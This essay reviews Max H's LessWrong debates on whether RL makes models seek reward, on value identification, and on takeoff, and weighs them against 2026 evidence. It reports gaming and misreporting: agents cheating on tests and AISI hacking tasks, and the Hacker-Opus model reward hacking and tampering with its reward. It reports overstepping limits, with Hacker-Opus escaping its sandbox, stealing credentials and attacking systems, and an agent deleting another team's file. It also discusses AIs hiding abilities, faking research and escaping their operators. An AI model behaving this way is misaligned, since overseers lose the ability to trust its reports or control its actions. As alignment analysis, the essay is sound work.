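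Max H then points out that the researchers do want high reward. They want methods that need little computing power and data, work in many domains, and can produce a single system with many skills. A high score in one Atari game doesn't satisfy them, since anyone can write an ordinary program for that. Max H guesses that a network trained to find cheese in a maze with Dreamer, a powerful and general RL method, would look more like a reward maximiser than a network whose makers only wanted something to study would.

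Turner agreed that this was worth pointing out, and considered a bet about Dreamer. But he thought the researchers' selection was probably too weak to produce networks that care about reward. His earlier answer also applies here, since researchers who select for high scores are also selecting for doing the task. The two kinds of selection differ only if a network can get a high score without doing the task, which is the case Max H's closing thought experiment describes.

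Alien scientists have captured a human and are training the captive to predict alien text. After every wrong answer, they operate on the captive's brain to make the right one more likely. They are very good at small adjustments but don't understand how the brain works as a whole. One day an instructor leaves the answers in view, perhaps because the aliens are blind and read by touch. The captive copies them, making an occasional deliberate mistake to avoid suspicion. Delighted by this apparent skill, the aliens put the captive to work, but the captive turns out to be bad at the job or, in the worst case, rebels and kills them to escape.

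The captive never comes to value a high score, so the story supports Turner. But the captive has a strong reason to manipulate the score. Max H uses this to suggest why inner alignment, the match between a model's goals and the goal it was trained on, could become a problem for more capable systems even though the problem hadn't appeared in any real system. In 2023 Max H doubted that the systems of the time had values at all.

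A commenter replied that the analogy with a human isn't much use, because a human starts out with goals and a network doesn't. In the commenter's view, training would reinforce cheating if the network happened to cheat, but we can learn little from that about training in which cheating isn't possible. Max H, who has worked in computer security, guessed that for roughly human-level agents, cheating in RL training as people actually implement it was "very, very possible." The commenter could believe that, but would be surprised if a network did it, unless what it was already learning led almost directly to the cheat. Training reinforces whatever has worked so far, and the commenter thought that this probably wouldn't lead to hacking.

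### Did they cheat?

AI models do cheat on tests. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported how often agents based on 20 models cheated at ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent that had to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

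The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in its hacking tests too. Models had to find a hidden "flag" while staying within set limits. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.4 broke the rules in 14.1% of 475 runs and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%. When AISI asked models about what they had done, they described it as wrong less than half the time.

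Max H's guess was about training, though. A model that gets away with cheating in training becomes more likely to cheat again, whereas cheating on a test doesn't change the model. Anthropic says this kind of cheating in RL becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained a large model on 80 of the company's real training environments, which they deliberately chose because they knew them to be hackable. They wanted to see what an ordinary training run might produce if nobody worked hard to prevent cheating. The model, which they call Hacker-Opus, learned to cheat. In simulated hacking tests, it also broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked another company's systems to get the answers. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

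So Max H was right that models of this kind could cheat in real training. The commenter's doubt about whether they would has held up less well, though Qi and colleagues had chosen environments where cheating was possible, so some cheats may have been easy for the model to find. The commenter was right that the captive's motives were a poor guide. Hacker-Opus needed no prior wish to escape, because training rewarded cheating. A rule in Pope's essay predicts this: training a model to do something in one situation makes it more likely to do similar things in similar situations. Pope meant the rule to be reassuring, but how reassuring it is depends on what behaviour developers actually reward.

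### Do they want reward?

Turner answered in 2025 that none of this showed that models want reward. People use "reward hacking" to mean both trying to raise the reward number for its own sake and finding an unintended way to do the task. Nearly all known cases were of the second kind, such as a model writing the expected test answers into a program instead of making the program work. In one experiment, Anthropic tried to lead Claude step by step toward changing its own reward function, and Claude did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

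Turner also gave up part of his 2022 argument, that agents would learn to care about other things before they knew what reward was. Language models are trained on text about reward before RL begins, so they may already have thoughts about it that RL can strengthen. He now considers reward-seeking more likely, but still predicts that ordinary RL won't produce a true reward optimizer on its own.

Two results from 2026 cast doubt on this. Højmark and colleagues took several versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in an RL run without safety training. They further trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy read that the grader preferred one coding style and that the model's user or developer preferred another, while the other copy read the reverse. The more often a model's style followed the grader's preference, the more it was seeking reward. Versions from later in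 the run generally sided with the grader more, but their response to other authorities changed much less. In a separate example, a late version of a model answered 4 when asked for a random odd number, after stray text suggested that a grader wanted even ones.

Hacker-Opus was willing to tamper with its own reward function, and its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader. This is much closer to what Turner thought unlikely, but it still isn't quite a reward optimizer in his sense, which requires a reliable preference for reward over the task itself. Højmark and colleagues don't try to distinguish a model that values the grader's approval from one that uses it to get something else. None of this contradicts Turner's claim that RL doesn't create a desire for reward by definition. But his expectation that reward would be only a secondary motive now looks doubtful for models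 whose training often rewards cheating.

The evidence doesn't fit Max H's captive very well either. The captive games the score to escape, but Qi and colleagues found no sign that Hacker-Opus was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond its current task. It seemed to aim for a high score, and it appeared aligned when there was no grader.

The aliens' misplaced confidence is more realistic. Qi and colleagues report that Hacker-Opus's misalignment is very hard to detect with ordinary behavioural tests. Anthropic has had the same trouble outside the experiment. After real security incidents involving its models, the company said its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe.

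## Do language models and gradual progress weaken the pessimistic case?

Hacker-Opus went wrong because its training rewarded cheating. MIRI's writers have also worried about an earlier step, telling a machine what people want. Matthew Barnett, one of their critics on LessWrong, thinks language models have made that step much easier than they expected. Paul Christiano expects AI to transform the economy and scientific research before any AI is able to take over, so people should at least have warning. Max H has answered both arguments, mostly in short comments.

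### Can a language model supply the values?

In Yudkowsky's parable *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, your mother is trapped in a burning building and you have a device that grants wishes. You wish for her to be further from the centre of the building, and the device throws her out of it. If you add that she must survive, she might still end up horribly burned. People value so many things that a short wish will always leave some of them out.

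Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, asks what MIRI used examples like this to show. His argument is about what MIRI called value identification, which means producing a function that scores how good any outcome is. An AI that merely understands human values could lie about them or stay silent, whereas the function's scores would be visible to engineers, who could give the function to a system that maximises whatever goal it receives. Barnett agrees that MIRI never doubted a superintelligence would understand human values, and he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about them.

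Barnett collects evidence that MIRI expected this to be hard. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and called this a pretty realistic picture of AI. GPT-4, by contrast, generally does what people mean and gives reasonable answers to ethical questions. Barnett expected that people would soon be able to ask a successor whether an outcome was good and get answers about as reliable as an ordinary person's. He thought MIRI should conclude that alignment is probably easier than it had believed.

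MIRI's writers answer that the hard part was always making an AI care. Soares says the "lion's share" of the problem is getting a powerful mind to pursue any chosen goal at all, rather than choosing the goal. But Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted that AI would reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. Barnett guesses that they expected machines to understand language only just before AGI, too late for anyone to use that ability in alignment.

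Yudkowsky and Barnett argued about this again in 2024. Yudkowsky objected that nobody can connect a function to an AI directly, because the function has to exist physically somewhere. If it takes the form of a person pressing a button, a capable AI may discover that drugging the person works just as well. Barnett was more hopeful that people could keep control of the judge. He argued that checking work tends to be easier than doing it, and that people can use tools without goals of their own to help.

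Max H also replied to Barnett, with more practical objections. Barnett had written that language models "demonstrated progress" on value identification, and Max H thought this assumed the trend would continue. Existing models made things up, judged unusual cases badly and were vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. Max H wouldn't want to use any of them as the standard for what is good. Future models might fix all this while keeping the useful properties, but it was too early to declare success.

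Max H also doubted that the useful properties mattered much. Programmers call a function pure if it always gives the same output for the same input and affects nothing else. A language model is a pure function if it chooses words without randomness. Purity makes ordinary software easier to test and reason about. But a language model consists of hundreds of gigabytes of numbers that nobody can read, so Max H thought calling it transparent was an exaggeration.

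Max H suggested replacing every call to the language model with a query to actual people. The result would be at least as direct and easy to understand. A model would be quicker and cheaper, and researchers could rerun it and study its insides more easily than a person's brain, but none of that helps if the ratings are poor. Max H added that anyone whose method needs more ratings than people can supply is probably on the wrong track anyway.

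This last argument is clever, but it creates a problem for MIRI. If a judge as good as an ordinary person is enough, value identification was never very hard, because engineers could always have asked people. Otherwise, MIRI needed to say what standard it had in mind. Barnett thinks that a higher standard would be unreasonable and that Yudkowsky's parable requires only the judgements already in the wisher's head.

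Max H also gives too little weight to speed. In the hypothetical tree search with 200 predictions, a person who spent ten minutes on each would need more than 33 hours, while a model that spent one second on each would finish in under four minutes. A language model could therefore serve as the evaluation function in Max H's own design, where a person would be far too slow.

But searching through many plans also makes the judge's mistakes more dangerous. Suppose a judge mistakes one terrible plan in 10,000 for an excellent one. Someone who asks about a few plans will probably never notice, but a system that searches a million will find about a hundred of these mistakes, and could easily choose one because it is looking for the highest score. So Max H has a good reason to want more than ordinary human reliability, although it applies to human judges too.

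Barnett's argument leaves open whether a model will act on the values it can describe. Anthropic has since found that teaching a model to talk about values can change how it behaves. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour in a test built on fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its results on the test but not on separate audits.

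This gives some support to a stronger claim than Barnett made, because training that drew on the models' knowledge of human values also made them behave better. But Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* makes the related criticism that Anthropic's reports give less and less reason to be confident that its models are aligned.

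Barnett was right that specifying human values well enough for everyday use would be easy. This removes one argument for pessimism, but there were always others. Anthropic reports trouble getting models to follow good values in every situation, which Soares said was most of the problem.

### Economic and atomic takeoff

Christiano's argument is about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI that transforms or takes over the world. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* gives his definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and an eight-year doubling similarly comes before a two-year doubling. Any other takeoff counts as fast.

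Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. The world economy grows at about 3%, which doubles it roughly every 23 years, so even a slow takeoff would be far faster than people are used to. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* criticizes the term because people hear "slow" and assume that powerful AI is a long way off. Christiano's definition concerns only the order of events.

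Max H proposed calling the two pictures economic and atomic takeoff. In an economic takeoff, AI makes the economy grow very fast before any AI can take over. In an atomic takeoff, an AI does something that physically transforms the world, such as releasing a super-virus, destroying every AI chip it doesn't control or building a structure around the sun to collect its energy. This doesn't have to involve tiny robots. The AI could act quickly, or gather resources while avoiding attention, and either way the takeover would seem extremely sudden to almost everyone.

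Max H thinks Christiano and Yudkowsky both expect an atomic takeoff eventually but disagree about whether an economic one will come first. He summarizes Christiano's answer as "probably yes" and Yudkowsky's as "maybe". This makes Yudkowsky sound more open to an economic takeoff than he has been. Yudkowsky has said he mainly expects economic growth of about 5% a year until everybody suddenly dies, with no period of explosive growth in between.

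The new terms are useful because people use words like "smooth" and "gradual" for two different things. AI models have improved fairly predictably as developers used more computing power. People often take this as evidence for Christiano, but Max H disagrees. A model that scores 70%, then 80%, then 90% on a coding test is improving steadily, but no one can tell from those scores when a company can let the model work without supervision, or when a model could break into a power grid.

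Max H thinks steady improvement may even count against Christiano's view, because it lets labs improve models faster than businesses can put them to use. Max H gave the example of OpenAI's o1, which was already "PhD level" in many fields but seemed unlikely to replace much human work before a better model made it obsolete. If this continues, a lab could build an AI able to take over while most businesses are still working out how to use its earlier models.

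This is a good reply to anyone who treats a straight line on a graph as proof of a gentle takeoff. But it isn't evidence for a sudden one, because slow adoption doesn't show how close the best models are to being able to take over. Labs also fund new models from sales and from investment that depends on expected sales. They can improve their models faster than the economy adopts them for a while, but eventually they have to show someone that the models are worth paying for.

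### Would an AI show what it can do?

Christiano also objects that Yudkowsky's stories skip the intermediate steps. By the time an AI could overpower humanity with nanotechnology, he argues, other AIs will either have killed people in more boring ways or greatly advanced human research. He also objects to the idea that an AI would hide its abilities while waiting for a chance to cause trouble. Developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things, and he argues that this training should weed out systems that hold back. Before anyone has an AI that can develop nanotechnology, there should be one that has done something slightly less impressive in public.

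Max H raised these points with someone who expected a relatively sudden takeoff. They thought that once AIs could develop numerical algorithms better than people can, AI would soon become hundreds of times more efficient, or more. Max H asked whether that would happen before or after people decisively lost control, and how many major technical contributions AIs would first make that their overseers could understand.

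Max H guessed that researchers would reach uncontrollable AI mostly by themselves, perhaps with some help from weaker systems. Max H thought that by the time an AI could run the research, it could also escape or deceive its operators fairly easily, and would probably do that first. Max H also considered whether an AI might stay and hand in fake research that nobody could reliably check. Faking research is often easier than doing it, but an AI with plans of its own would usually do better to escape.

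This answers Christiano's first objection more directly than his second. His argument requires AI to become very useful before it becomes very dangerous, and Max H thinks the same skills make it both. But an AI has to do impressive work in training before it gets the chance to escape, so Christiano can still expect people to see much of what it can do, though they might not see its goals. Training that rewards impressive work selects for ability, and Hacker-Opus scored highly while behaving badly.

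### Proofs, jobs and unreleased models

Events in mathematics have favored Christiano's view. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). OpenAI withdrew the three because of a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026).

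These are major technical contributions that people can inspect, and they count against a scenario in which AIs contribute little before taking over. But a proof needs no factory, customer or licence, so success in mathematics is weak evidence that AI will transform the rest of the economy in time. Nor does it rule out that a later, more capable system will hide something.

AI research has changed less than the mathematics might suggest. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but the company had seen no significant acceleration in its own AI progress. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. But in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026), The News International quoted the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, calling AI's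 help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Max H's prediction is about AI that runs the research process by itself. People are still heavily involved, at least at Google, so nobody has tested whether escape would come first.

The job market shows little sign of an economic takeoff. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. US unemployment was 4.0% in November (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, December 2026).

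Events so far seem to support Max H's remark about o1, since AI has gone from o1 to solving open problems in mathematics without replacing most workers. But Christiano's definition is about output, and employment is only a rough guide to output, which could rise quickly while people kept their jobs. Still, growth of 19% a year would be easy to notice, and these figures don't look like that. Max H would expect such figures if labs were advancing faster than the economy, but Christiano would also expect them shortly before an economic takeoff.

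The strongest support for Max H comes from *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026), which reports that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. According to the article, these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the strongest can be released safely, and staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A model that a company never sells can't do much for economic growth, however capable it is. If labs kept improving such models in private, the public might see only a small part of what they could do.

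That would make an atomic takeoff without an economic one easier to imagine. But the report doesn't show that any AI is hiding its abilities. Employees know these models are powerful, and the companies are withholding them. Some insiders also think the problem is fixable. OpenAI's mathematics model was unreleased too, and the public learned what it could do because OpenAI published the results.

### Have events overtaken Yudkowsky's models?

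On 1 January 2024, before both the exchange with Barnett and the comment on takeoff terms, Max H responded to a broader complaint in *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*. Some people on LessWrong thought that Yudkowsky's ideas had once been plausible but that language models and gradual progress had since made other theories look better. They thought any reasonable person should have moved away from Yudkowsky's view, even if nobody could say by how much. Max H's post is mostly about what people must do before they can claim that evidence favours one theory over another, rather than about AI itself.

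Bayesian updating means changing your confidence in a theory according to how well it predicted what you saw. If an event was four times as likely under theory A as under theory B, the odds of A against B should quadruple. Max H argues that you can't make this comparison unless you understand each theory well enough to imagine living in a world where it is true. This is easy for a coin or a medical test, but for someone else's theory of how AGI will arrive, Max H thinks you should at least be able to describe it so well that its supporters would take you for one of them.

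You also need a theory that explains most of the evidence. In a murder mystery, you can't easily judge how strongly a clue points to the butler until you have some idea of how he could have done it. Max H thinks people sometimes announce that they have updated their views before they have a plausible explanation of the facts.

The most useful warning is against counting the same evidence twice. If a rapid COVID test misses an infection, a second test of the same kind may well miss it too. Similarly, GPT-4 and the success of human feedback in controlling it may have surprised someone with a particular theory of AI. But after that, they shouldn't be very surprised when researchers find other ways to control the same sort of model, such as retraining a small part of it or adjusting its internal activity.

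Counting related developments as independent evidence can greatly inflate the odds. Suppose someone starts with even odds between an optimistic and a pessimistic theory, and GPT-4 was four times as likely under the optimistic one. The odds are now 4 to 1 in favor of the optimistic theory. Three papers on controlling GPT-4 then come out. If the person treats each paper as another fourfold update, the odds rise to 256 to 1. If the papers were equally likely under both theories once GPT-4 existed, the odds stay at 4 to 1.

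Max H is right about this, but the evidence should still count once. Pessimists have to follow the same rule. Once someone has learned that rewarding cheating produces models that cheat, they shouldn't treat ten more examples of cheating as ten new reasons to expect extinction.

Max H claims that people can leave out priors, their degrees of belief before seeing the evidence, and compare how well each theory predicts that evidence. The best reply in the comments was that theories contain unknown quantities of their own. The commenter imagined intelligence agencies secretly helping or hindering AI companies. If one company makes rapid progress and another doesn't, this might suggest interference, but only if you already believed that companies left alone would progress at similar speeds. Similarly, whether a few years of useful, fairly obedient AI count against Yudkowsky's view depends on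 how long you thought such a period would last if he were right.

Another reader asked whether Max H was contrasting imagining the other side's theory from the inside with finding something to bet on. Max H said that was roughly right, and that people can resolve a disagreement by looking for predictions to bet on or by exploring why they disagree. Betting keeps an argument grounded in reality, but it favours topics that are easy to bet on. Exploring the reasons covers more ground, but it can turn into navel-gazing. Max H thought both were useful, and that careful talk of evidence and probability was at least as helpful for exploring the reasons as for betting, because it could locate a disagreement even if it led to no bet.

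Max H promised a later post on which events had changed Max H's views and what might change them in future. That would address a harsher complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), which argues that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could prove wrong. One reader of the essay replied that Yudkowsky had long ago anticipated the demand that only empirical evidence should count. But other kinds of argument can support a theory without making it testable, and if a theory predicts nothing before the final disaster, misbehavior by today's models can't be evidence for it either.

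The distinction between economic and atomic takeoff makes part of the disagreement testable. If world output doubled in four years while people were still in charge, Yudkowsky's main expectation about growth would be wrong, whatever happened afterwards. It would be much harder to prove Christiano wrong in time for the answer to be useful.
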